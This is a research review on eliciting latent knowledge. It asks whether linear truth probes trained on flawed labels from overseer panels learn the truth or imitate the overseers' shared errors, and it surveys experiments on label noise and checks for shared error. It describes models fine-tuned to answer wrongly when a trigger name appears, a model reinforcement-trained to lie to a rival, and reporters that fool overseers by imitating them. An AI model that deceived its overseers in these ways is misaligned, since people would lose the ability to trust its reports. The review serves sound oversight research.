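A probe that predicts the overseers' answers fits all of their labels, while a probe that tracks the truth fits only the correct ones. Training should therefore produce the first probe, which will be wrong where the overseers are wrong, and those are the cases where people need it. If the overseers never erred, the labels would not favour either probe, and the outcome would depend on which one the training method learns more easily.

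Mallen and colleagues provide evidence for the first premise. They trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A linear probe trained on correct labels still separated true from false in those prompts, with an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in prompts the models answered correctly. The second premise is plausible for language models, since predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they believe. Christiano and colleagues likewise expect a capable predictor to already contain a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter that imitates people could reuse. The third premise holds for any panel with a shared blind spot.

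Training on a panel's labels favours a probe that imitates the panel over one that follows the truth. Suppose a very large panel has a blind spot covering a tenth of claims, so that its aggregated labels are wrong on exactly those claims. A probe that follows the truth agrees with 90% of the labels. Its lowest possible logistic loss is 0.325 per claim, reached by scoring every true claim 0.9 and every false one 0.1. A probe that imitates the panel can reduce its loss to almost zero.

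### Is imitation harder to learn?

Most objections are to the fourth premise, because training depends on more than the fit. It may also favour simple solutions, and a linear probe can't represent complicated ones.

Imitating a person seems more complicated than reporting a fact, since it requires a description of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues reply that this description has a fixed size, whereas translating the AI's internal state into human terms gets harder as that state becomes larger and less familiar. At some point translation becomes more complicated than imitation. The objection therefore depends on the AI representing the world roughly as people do. This seems reasonable for claims about cities, but less so for claims that only a more capable system can check.

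Both solutions for a linear probe are lists of 4,096 weights, so truth has no advantage in the number of weights. The probe can't simulate anyone, so it can imitate the panel only if the panel's answer is already a direction in the activations or a weighted sum of other directions. In some cases it is neither. Suppose the activations have one direction for truth and another that marks the blind spot, but none for the panel's opinion. In a balanced blind spot like the one in the example, the panel's label is the truth with its sign reversed, and no weighted sum of the two directions can reverse the sign only there. The best linear fit therefore uses only the truth direction, and it classifies every claim correctly even though a tenth of its training labels are wrong.

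This result depends on the overseers both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones in the blind spot. If they accept every claim there, their label is "true or in the blind spot", which a weighted sum can easily reproduce, as with the panel that was misled by confident wording. Including the negation of every claim might help, because a physicist in 1880 who accepted "Light waves travel through an aether" would have rejected its negation, making one error of each kind. But if the activations have a direction for "most people would agree with this", the probe can use it whether or not the errors balance.

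Limiting a probe's capacity can also keep it from learning truth. If plausibility is easy to read from the activations and truth isn't, a simple probe will learn plausibility, so the limit helps only when truth is the easier of the two to read. In the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, claims that took several steps to check remained difficult for probes even with correct labels.

Reading an earlier layer, before the model has computed what people would say, may not keep a probe from learning their shared error. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar idea, penalising a reporter for relying on late parts of the model's computation, and gave a counterexample. A robber first tampers with the camera and then decides whether to steal the diamond. The tampering settles what a person will believe before the diamond's fate is decided, so the penalty favours a reporter that imitates the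 person's belief over one that reports what happened.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 further proposals and gives counterexamples to the main kinds. One proposal requires a reporter's answers to change gradually when the situation does. For example, a robber might cover the camera with a fake picture a little faster in each of a series of thefts, until the switch happens between two frames. What really happened hardly changes from one theft to the next, but an imitating reporter's answer suddenly flips. The counterexample is a model that represents the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect on meaning. Another proposal compresses the model's internal state so that a reporter can still answer questions but can't tell what a person would see. The Alignment Research Center replied that the compression could work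 by simulating a person, but conceded that this may take too much computation and that the proposal seems to make imitation harder.

These counterexamples show that an approach can fail for some conceivable model, but they are weak evidence about whether it fails for the models people actually train. A linear probe is also far simpler than the reporters that either document describes.

### Would a more varied panel help?

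A probe trained on the labels of many overseers only has to predict one aggregated label per claim. This is easier than imitating a single overseer, because aggregation averages out each overseer's quirks and keeps what they have in common.

A varied panel also makes the majority's blind spot smaller. Suppose three overseers each have a blind spot covering 10% of the claims and make no other errors. The majority is wrong on 10% of the claims if the blind spots coincide, but on only 2.8% if they are independent. The lower error rate assumes that the overseers differ in the errors that matter, and varied votes on other claims are no evidence that they do.

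Gun later ran two more models on the same passages, which provides a small test of whether new models can correct shared errors. The four original systems had all answered no on 310 filings until attached loan documents were counted, and both new models' answers changed in the same way on 270 of them, so new models helped little when a rule excluded the evidence for every model. On another 56 filings, all four original systems had extracted a threshold from the main text but wrongly tagged it as something other than debt, most often as a regulatory requirement for banks' capital. One of the new models tagged enough correctly to flag 41 of these filings. A different model can therefore correct a shared misjudgment, but not the effects of a shared source or a shared instruction. The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shared a misjudgment of this kind. On the 51 MNLI items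 that they all got wrong, about half of the errors were judgments that there was a contradiction when there was none.

### Small blind spots

If the whole panel is wrong on only a few claims, the labels favour imitation only slightly, and a preference for simple solutions might outweigh that. The table shows how much lower the total logistic loss of an imitating probe can be on 10,000 claims, compared with a probe that follows the truth:

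| Share of claims in the blind spot | Advantage of imitation |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 3,250 |
| 1% | 560 |
| 0.1% | 79 |
| 0.01% (one claim) | 10 |

To favour truth, the training method would have to penalise the imitating probe by more than this advantage. For a blind spot covering a given share of claims, the advantage grows in proportion to the number of claims, so more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. A penalty large enough for 10,000 claims may be too small for a million.

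Christiano and colleagues suggest that a small number of errors could also be easier to find. If a few labels determine which reporter training produces, those labels must have an unusually large influence on the result. Researchers could measure that influence, then relabel those claims more carefully or discard them. But they would first need some questions on which they expect the two reporters to disagree, so someone would have to suspect where the blind spot is.

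Blind spots that are rare among ordinary claims can be common among the hard claims that people consult a probe about. If a panel's shared blind spot covers 1% of ordinary claims, a probe that imitates the panel could be 99% accurate on ordinary claims, but we could not infer its accuracy on hard claims from that figure.

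## What probes trained on flawed labels have learned in experiments

When overseers share an error, a probe that imitates the panel fits their labels best, but training doesn't always produce the best-fitting probe. A probe is more accurate than its labels if it corrects more errors than it adds. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong and the probe disagrees with 5% of the correct ones, which lowers its accuracy by about 4 points. It then has to correct at least about 28% of the wrong labels to be as accurate as the labels.

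How hard it is to learn truth from flawed labels depends on which claims are mislabelled. The clearest case is a difference-in-means probe, whose weight vector is the average activation for claims labelled "true" minus the average for claims labelled "false". Suppose half the claims are true and someone flips a random 15% of the labels. About 15% of the claims in each group now belong in the other, so the difference shrinks to 70% of its length but still points the same way. The probe needs about twice as many claims (1/0.7²) to find that direction equally precisely, and with enough claims, it will rank them as well as a probe trained on correct labels.

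Suppose the same number of wrong labels all fall on confidently worded false claims, and confident wording is otherwise unrelated to truth. Of the claims labelled "true", 62% are confidently worded, compared with 29% of those labelled "false", so the probe's weight vector also points partly towards confidence. If truth and wording shift the activations in perpendicular directions, and wording shifts them more than about 1.5 times as far as truth does, the probe gets every confident false claim wrong, even if it is trained on more claims.

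### Correct and incorrect labels for the same model

In a 2023 experiment, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on correct labels and on systematically wrong ones. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 12 sets of true/false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When Bob judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, his answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

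The main test was whether a probe that had only seen Alice's prompts would find the truth in Bob's:

| Training labels | Training prompts | AUC on Bob's hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's answers | Bob's | 0.53 |
| Correct answers | Alice's, easy questions only | 0.79 |
| Correct answers | Bob's | 0.86 |

The middle row shows the main result. The same kind of probe scored 0.87 when it was trained and tested on Alice's prompts, so the best of seven methods closed 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87. It closed 89% when the training questions were as hard as the test questions.

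The top row matters more for a panel. A probe trained on Bob's answers barely beat chance, although the truth could be read from the same activations. On subtraction it scored 0.37, so it tended to rank false claims above true ones. Such a probe also didn't switch to the correct answers when Mallen and colleagues applied it to Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. It had apparently learned Bob's rule. Systematic errors did produce imitation here, but the test was severe, because Bob errs far more often than a reasonable panel would and the fine-tuned model has to represent his answer to give it.

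Probes trained on Alice's labels usually tracked the correct answer in Bob's prompts when they were in the middle layers, but those in later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's questions, a rule that requires no labels for Bob's questions. When they fine-tuned all the models' weights instead of a small add-on, the best method closed 69% of the gap, down from 76%.

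### When truth and a rival always coincide

In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the labels can't determine which of the two a probe learns. Mallen and colleagues noted this ambiguity, and found that probes on the models' middle layers mostly learned to track the correct answer. Jayabahu, in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls the ambiguity perfect aliasing and describes cases where probes learned to track the model's upcoming answer instead.

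In Jayabahu's experiment, a language model plays a game in which the prompt gives it a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The prescribed answer is the true bit for an ally and the opposite bit for a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change every time so that a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

Reinforcement learning taught Gemma-2-9B to lie to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally then had an AUC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with the rival, averaged over three training runs. It ranked truth and falsehood almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The activations therefore still encoded the truth, and the first probe's failure was not evidence otherwise.

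The mixed training set was also about twice as large (700 conversations instead of roughly 350), and Jayabahu didn't repeat the comparison with equal numbers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. There is still a logical reason to think that separating them matters. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, so no weighted sum of "prescribed answer" and "who is asking" can reproduce it. A linear probe that fits both kinds of conversation must be using some other information.

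A probe that scores well on familiar cases can still fail on unfamiliar ones. In another test, two probes differed only in the wording of the instructions in their training examples. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with the ally, but on the same conversations with the rival, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Neither experiment measures how often the ambiguity resolves badly in ordinary use. Two of Jayabahu's models gave the rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and in those models the probes trained only on the ally's conversations scored 0.815 and 0.969. Even in the models with reversed probes, probes in earlier layers often ranked the rival's conversations correctly, which fits the results of Mallen and colleagues. The game is also much simpler than judging claims. The prompt states the bit, so a probe might only be finding a stored copy of it.

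Negation causes a similar problem with ordinary facts. In early layers, probes trained on plain statements about cities failed on the negated versions. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and the direction that doesn't reverse explained more in the middle layers. Training on both plain and negated statements separates the two directions at any layer where the activations contain both.

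### Which claims should a panel label?

These results suggest giving the panel claims on which truth and its likely rivals disagree, but this helps only if the panel labels those claims well. Suppose a rival feature, such as confident wording, agrees with the truth on some claims and disagrees on others. Both features are equally easy to read, and the panel labels 95% of the claims correctly when they agree. With plenty of data, a logistic probe's weights depend on how often the panel is right when they disagree:

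| Panel's accuracy when the features disagree | Weight on truth | Weight on the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.9 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of such claims. More of them make the weights more precise, but the probe will still rely on the rival feature more than on truth if that feature misleads the panel most of the time. The panel should therefore label claims where the rival feature points to the wrong answer but the overseers can still find the right one. Examples include confidently stated sums with wrong results and hesitantly worded true statements that anyone can look up.

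Including popular misconceptions among the training claims would help to separate truth from "what most people believe". If the overseers know that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 5 cents, they will label "The ball costs 10 cents" false, and training will penalise a probe that follows popular opinion. But no choice of claims can separate truth from "what this panel believes", even if the panel is made up of experts, because its labels follow its beliefs on every claim.

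### Features more salient than truth

Easy claims can rule out a rival only if what the probe learns from them carries over to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this under difficult conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained probes on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then compared these probes with methods that use no labels. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives a statement and its contradiction opposite, confident scores. Another takes the direction in which such pairs differ most.

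A test of salience used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. With extra punctuation, accuracy mostly stayed within 5 points of the original, and with a changed verb tense, within 2. The features were unrelated to truth, so the drop in accuracy came from how noticeable they were to the model, as in the earlier calculation with confident wording.

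Changing the question often didn't help. On a set of political statements, the researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct. Nearly every method's predictions still matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts.

Unbalanced training data made it harder to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. No method that used those examples had an AUC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead of those examples reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance isn't always harmful, however. On the mathematics problems, the methods without labels did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right.

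The last test mixed mathematics with political value statements that have no correct answer. A good method would give the political statements scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% means that a method is as confident about politics as about mathematics. Every realistic method stayed below 60%, although some ranked the mathematical solutions well. Dawid–Skene could make this worse for a panel of overseers because it assumes that every claim is true or false. If the overseers share a political leaning, it will turn their agreement into confident labels for the political statements.

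Combining many probes helped somewhat. In one version, 128 or 256 probes voted on each claim, and the researchers reversed any probe that disagreed with the current majority more often than it agreed. Like a vote among overseers, this vote gives the wrong answer when most of the voters are wrong. Only ensembles built from the strongest directions of variation avoided the failure on political statements. Other methods used the easy labelled data to weight the probes or to help train a single probe. None of these methods was reliable across all three challenges.

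These experiments contain no flawed labels, so they don't measure how much noise a probe tolerates. The researchers also used true answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true", which gave the methods without labels some help.

### Random and systematic noise on the same benchmark

TRIVIA+, the benchmark from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, allows a more direct comparison. It contains 3,224 answers that language models gave to questions about supplied documents, and the task is to detect answers the documents don't support. Besides carefully checked labels, it has four sets of flawed labels for training. In one, the researchers flipped labels at random. Two others use real disagreements among the annotators, with one set drawn from one or a few people and the other from the whole pool. The fourth comes from an AI judge. Errors in the last three sets depend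 on the answer, because people and AI judges tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of text.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on each set and tested it against the checked labels. This is a larger change than training a probe, but it shows what each kind of error does:

| Training labels | Kind of error | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checked labels | – | 66.3 | 72.7% |
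| Random flips | Random | 63.1 | 73.2% |
| Dissent from selected annotators | Systematic | 63.8 | 69.8% |
| Dissent from all annotators | Systematic | 63.2 | 68.4% |
| AI judge | Systematic | 64.3 | 70.1% |

Systematic errors lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points while random flips did not lower it at all, but F1 fell by about the same amount in every case. The paper's introduction says that errors that depend on the answer hurt detection significantly, but its results section reports no significant difference between the kinds of error. The results section's conclusion is better supported, because the test set was only part of the 3,224 answers and gaps of a point or two could easily be chance. The paper does cite an earlier study in which BERT, a smaller language model, performed well with random noise but badly with errors from automatic labelling.

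None of the detectors was more accurate than its training labels. The paper reports a 15% error rate for the flawed sets, so about 85% of their labels should be correct, while the detectors were right about 70% of the time. The AI judge's labels may be worse than stated, since the judge was right on only 74.9% of the benchmark, but that is still more accurate than the detector trained on them. A detector trained on checked labels was only 72.7% accurate, so the main obstacle was the difficulty of the task, not the label noise.

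Flawed labels did far more damage when the researchers used them to measure performance. One detector was an AI judge with three worked examples in its prompt. Its accuracy was 73.8% against the checked labels but appeared to be 93.0% against the flawed ones, which came from another version of the same judge. The two versions made many of the same mistakes.

Random flips instead lowered the same detector's apparent accuracy to 65.6%. This is close to what simple arithmetic predicts, since a detector that is right on 73.8% of the answers should match labels with 15% random flips on 0.738 × 0.85 + 0.262 × 0.15, or 66.7%. Anyone who knew the flip rate could work backwards to the real accuracy. The 93.0% can't be corrected this way, because it depends on how many mistakes the detector and the labels share. A probe's agreement with its own panel is just as hard to interpret, for the same reason.

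### Students of weak teachers

A larger body of research asks whether a strong model can surpass a weaker one that labels its training data. In 2023, Collin Burns (the lead author of the paper on latent knowledge) and other colleagues found that it often can, and called the effect weak-to-strong generalization. The usual explanation is that the student can't reproduce all of the teacher's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a linear student, which could be a linear probe, trained with squared error. Let A be the error the student would have with perfect labels. If the student finds the best fit it can represent, then

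student's error = A + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

improvement over the teacher = the part it cannot represent − A

Suppose a teacher's error is 5 and A is 1. If the student can represent only 1 unit of the teacher's error, its own error is 2, but if it can represent all 5 units, its error is 6, which is worse than the teacher's. A probe can represent whatever part of the error a weighted sum of the activations can predict. With enough claims, it can't represent most of an overseer's random mistakes, but it can probably represent a habit of accepting long answers.

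An overseer's accuracy is therefore an incomplete guide to how useful its labels are. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between teachers' accuracy and their value to a student was 0.70 when their errors had no particular structure, but 0.34 when the errors were structured. The panel's votes can't supply the missing information. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, teachers and trained students. Only the unseen truth differs. The first teacher's student has an error 3 units lower than its teacher's in the first situation and 1 unit higher in the second. The best weights for the two teachers also reverse, from 3/8 and 5/8 to 5/8 and 3/8.

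Experiments with several real teachers show modest gains. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on labels from a group of weaker models. Compared with labels from a single weak model, this raised its accuracy by 2 to 3.2 percentage points on three sets of questions, and by 1.2 to 2.4 points when the test questions were harder than those in training. But the group was about as accurate as a strong student, so much of the benefit seems to have come from combining the teachers, and little from the student correcting them.

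Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that a strong student trained in the ordinary way often does worse than its weak teachers when the test data differ from the training data. Their method learns how much weight to give each teacher while it trains the student, and it beat other methods by over 30% on tasks outside the training distribution. It gave more weight to the more accurate teachers, which is sensible but, according to Li and Cai's analysis, not always best for the student. The method in *Trust Functions* (2026) instead estimates, before training starts, which of a weak teacher's labels to trust.

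The teachers in the experiments by Agrawal et al. and Jeon et al. were real models, so their errors were largely systematic. Neither experiment compared these errors with random ones at the same rate, so we can't tell how much of the students' remaining error came from imitating their teachers. The earlier finding by Goel et al. that students gain more when they and their teachers make different mistakes suggests that a considerable share did.

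### No direct test so far

No published study seems to have trained a truth probe on labels estimated from several overseers, by Dawid–Skene or a similar method, and compared it with true labels. Researchers often train probes for hard questions on a single judge's labels. For example, in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), one language model marks the unsupported parts of each answer, and a detector learns to predict those marks from internal signals.

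Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, came closest to training probes on the labels of several unreliable overseers. They had Llama-2-7B answer questions about Wikipedia passages and stored its activations with two labels per answer, one from an AI judge and one from comparing the answer with reference answers, first by exact match and then by similarity of meaning. They trained their probes on the judge's label alone and left combining the two to future work. The best probe had an AUC of 0.858 on 5,000 new answers, but no person had checked the test labels, so a probe that had learned the judge's mistakes could still score well.

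Other studies have trained models on labels from several annotators without using probes. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments with an unstated premise, trains a text classifier on Dawid–Skene probabilities instead of majority labels. In *REALM* (2026), fine-tuning a language model while estimating each annotator's reliability worked better than aggregating the labels first. Joint training also did best in the photograph experiments described earlier, which resemble probing more closely.

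A direct test would need claims that the researchers know to be true or false but the overseers often misjudge, such as claims about competition mathematics or programs with hidden bugs. The model's activations should contain information about the truth that the overseers lack, or the probe cannot use them to correct the labels. At least five overseers would label every claim. The researchers would train the same linear probe separately on labels from the best single overseer, the majority vote, Dawid–Skene, and a method that allows for correlated errors, and on the true labels.

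The probe trained on true labels is necessary because label quality isn't the only thing that limits a probe's accuracy. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested probes on text with typos, unusual word order or translation into another language. Probes that separated true from false almost perfectly on the original statements did steadily worse as the text became less like typical training data.

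To separate random from systematic error, the researchers could use the true labels to shuffle the votes in two ways. In one, they move each claim's complete set of votes to another claim with the same true label. In the other, they do this separately for each overseer:

| Votes | Overseers err together | Errors depend on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As given | Yes | Yes |
| Complete sets shuffled | Yes | No |
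| Each overseer's votes shuffled separately | No | No |

Every overseer has the same error rates in all three versions. Shuffling complete sets of votes also leaves the accuracy of the aggregated labels unchanged, because each pattern of votes stays as common among true claims, and among false ones, as it was before. If the probe does much better with these shuffled votes than with the original ones, the difference must come from errors in the original votes that it could predict from the activations. Theory suggests that the probe would do well with the shuffled votes even though the overseers still err together, because errors unrelated to a claim's content average out over many claims.

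The most informative result would be the probe's accuracy on test claims that the panel's original votes mislabeled. A probe that perfectly imitated those votes would get all of these claims wrong. If the votes mislabeled 15% of 2,000 test claims, the researchers would have 300 such claims, enough to measure the probe's accuracy on them with a standard error of at most 3 percentage points. They would have to choose the layer and the length of training without looking at the true labels, as would anyone using the method on hard questions.

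## Checks that need no trusted labels

A panel's votes can't reveal an error that every overseer shares, because the votes would be the same if the truth values of the claims in that blind spot were reversed. Asking the same overseers more questions can narrow the possibilities, since any explanation of the votes then has to fit the new answers too. Researchers have tried asking about the opposite claim, asking again with evidence against the answer, asking under altered conditions, and asking overseers to predict one another's answers. These checks don't require trusted labels, meaning labels from a more expensive source that doesn't share the panel's errors, but each needs its own assumption.

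### Accepting a claim and its opposite

An overseer who accepts both 61 < 72 and 61 > 72 must be wrong about one of them. If two overseers each accept both statements, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which statement is false. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses such contradictions to calculate the minimum rate at which two overseers are wrong together.

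They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both overseers accept. If the overseers accept false claims at rates a₁ and a₂, and their errors on false claims have a correlation of ρ, rearranging the earlier correlation formula gives

false agreement = a₁a₂ + ρ · √(a₁(1 − a₁) · a₂(1 − a₂))

The first term is the false agreement that independent errors would produce. With error rates of 10% and 5%, for example, false agreement is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the first overseer makes every error the second one makes. Measuring false agreement directly requires true labels.

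To get a minimum without them, pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. An overseer who accepts the false claim either accepts the true one as well, which is a contradiction, or rejects it, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. False agreement therefore has four parts:

false agreement = P(both contradict themselves) + P(only the first does, and the second flips) + P(only the second does, and the first flips) + P(both flip)

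Only the first part is observable, because it is the share of pairs in which both overseers accept both claims. The other parts can't be negative, so false agreement is at least as large as the first part.

Suppose two overseers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim, and these contradictions show that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one overseer rejects the true claim, so the verdicts look the same as agreement on a true claim.

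False agreement also has a maximum, but it is rarely useful. Suppose that in 75 of the remaining pairs, the true claim is the only one that both overseers accept. Adding the 4 undetected errors gives 79 pairs with exactly one jointly accepted claim. Swapping the true labels in any of these pairs would not change a verdict, so false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 85%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that neither limit can be tightened without assumptions about which claims are true.

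The calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it assumes that exactly one claim in each pair is true. "This drug raises blood pressure" and "This drug lowers blood pressure" might both be true for different patients. An overseer who correctly accepted both would seem to have made an error.

The same idea applies to the labels a probe trains on. If the aggregated labels of a claim and its opposite are both "true", one of them is wrong, and it would make sense to drop the pair or label both claims 0.5. This wouldn't have helped with the aether, though, because the physicists' answers about it were consistent.

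### Fifteen models and their probes

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), questions about a passage (BoolQ), whether one text implies another (RTE), and whether a film review is positive (IMDB). This gave 498 combinations of one dataset and two models.

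For each model, they compared the model's own answer, based on the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true, with the output of a linear probe on its final layer. They trained the probes on correct labels, so the results can't show how many errors probes would share after training on a panel's labels.

At the models' own thresholds, both answers were "Yes" for 30.2% of false claims, mainly because the models said "Yes" too often. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted each model's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as its probe. With difference-in-means probes, the results were:

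| | Models' answers | Probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated than those of the models' answers, and with logistic probes the correlation was clearly higher. This was partly because both probes in a pair had trained on the same claims, but training them on separate halves of the claims lowered the correlation by only 0.04. These results give little support to the earlier hope that a probe would make different errors, at least for two probes on different models. The study didn't measure whether a probe's errors match those of human overseers.

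The gain also varied by dataset. Probes cut false agreement on misconceptions from 21.0% to 10.2%. They made no clear difference on simple facts and did slightly worse than the models' answers on questions about a passage.

Choosing models from different families helped little. For difference-in-means probes, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

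### How much the contradictions reveal

Four of the datasets allowed claims to be paired with opposites. (TruthfulQA didn't, because its wrong answers aren't logical opposites of the right ones.) The table shows what share of false agreement the contradictions revealed, using difference-in-means probes:

| | Simple facts | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models' answers, own threshold | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
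| Models' answers, adjusted threshold | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes trained on one claim per pair | 81% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| Probes trained on both claims | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The check works best on overseers who accept almost anything, since they often accept both claims in a contradictory pair. It finds far fewer contradictions once that bias is gone. On BoolQ, probes trained on both claims of each pair had learned to give consistent answers, and both probes flipped in 73% of their shared errors. So training on negations, which might help a probe separate truth from other features, can leave fewer contradictions to find. Contrast-consistent search has the same drawback because it rewards consistency directly.

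For claims other than the simple facts, the guaranteed minimum was well below the real error rate. With adjusted thresholds, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, depending on the dataset and the kind of probe used to set the threshold. The minimum that could be proved from the contradictions was only 2% to 11%.

Many contradictions are therefore strong evidence that the labels aren't good, while having few is only weak evidence that they are. A high count can also show that other methods' estimates are overconfident.

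Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether Dawid–Skene could set a useful upper limit on false agreement. The number of false claims that two overseers both accept can't exceed the number that either one accepts, so the lower of their two estimated error rates should be an upper limit. On the film reviews, measured false agreement exceeded this limit in 51 of 78 pairs for the models' answers, and in 53 and 51 pairs for the two kinds of probe. The limit failed less often on the other datasets, and never for logistic probes on BoolQ. Even where the limit held, the estimates may have been wrong, since an estimated error rate can be too low and still exceed false agreement.

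### Asking again with evidence against the answer

When overseers agree on an answer, one can show them evidence against it and see whether they change their minds. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tests this on multiple-choice medical questions. Its "panel" was a single model, Qwen3-8B, that answered each question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On a much harder set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

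For each unanimous answer, the procedure had three steps:

1. The model wrote search queries for evidence that might contradict the answer.
2. A search system retrieved up to eight documents from a medical collection.
3. The model answered eight more times with the documents in its prompt, along with an instruction to change its answer only if the evidence justified it.

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as changed if the majority no longer chose it. Across three sets of questions, 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

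The documents caused the difference. On MedQA, 14.0% of wrong answers and 4.2% of correct ones changed. The challenging instruction without documents changed none of the 746 answers, and documents about other questions changed 1.0% of the wrong answers and 0.2% of the correct ones. The relevant documents with a neutral instruction changed 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the correct ones.

For MedQA, these rates mean that about 14 wrong answers and 27 correct ones changed. About 34% of the changed answers had originally been wrong, so a change is a good reason to check a label. Replacing the old answers with the new ones would make the labels worse, since it would lose 27 correct labels and gain at most 14. The 705 answers that didn't change included 86 wrong ones, an error rate of 12.2%. The error rate before the challenge was 13.4%, so an answer that survived the challenge was only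 slightly more trustworthy.

Models also differ in how readily they change their answers. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28.3% of its correct ones. Without some true labels, a researcher wouldn't know whether a model that often changes its answers is correcting errors or just being agreeable.

The method assumes that a search is more likely to turn up convincing evidence against wrong answers than against right ones, and that overseers can recognise it. This is plausible when the overseers have overlooked an exception in a medical guideline, but less so when the documents contain the same error or the overseers repeat the misreading that led to their original answer. In Gun's study of loan agreements, searching the full filings might have turned up clauses that the passage-selection rules had left out, but it wouldn't have corrected the instructions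 that asked for too narrow a kind of clause.

Wang and colleagues also compared the reasons behind each unanimous answer, expecting a shared mistake to come with eight different justifications. A score for how well the reasons supported one another had an AUC of only 0.587 for separating correct from wrong answers on MedQA. One reason may be that models with the same misconception often justify their answer the same way. For example, four models counted the accelerating phase of a particle accelerator in the same way. The share of answers that survived the counter-evidence had an AUC of 0.642, and the two measures together reached 0.685.

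Because the eight answers came from one model, the study doesn't show how a panel of different models or people would respond.

### Ranking verdicts by risk

A less demanding approach is to look for signs that a verdict could easily have gone the other way. Two claims can receive the same votes even though the overseers were nearly certain about one and barely leaned either way on the other. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses such differences to rank verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong. Its judges choose between two options, A and B, and the method uses the probability each judge gives to A.

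They first fit a statistical model to these probabilities, without any true labels. It describes the log-odds that judge j gives to option A on item i as

aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + an effect of the judging conditions + noise

Here qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on the item, aⱼ is how strongly the judge follows that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general lean towards A. (The letters a and q have different meanings here than in the Dawid–Skene model.) The conditions include the order of the two options and how strict the instructions are. The fitted model then predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' answers, which gives three warning signs:

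- The average predicted probability is close to one half.
- The judges are uncertain, or their probabilities differ from the predictions.
- The model predicts that a change in the conditions would shift the probabilities a lot.

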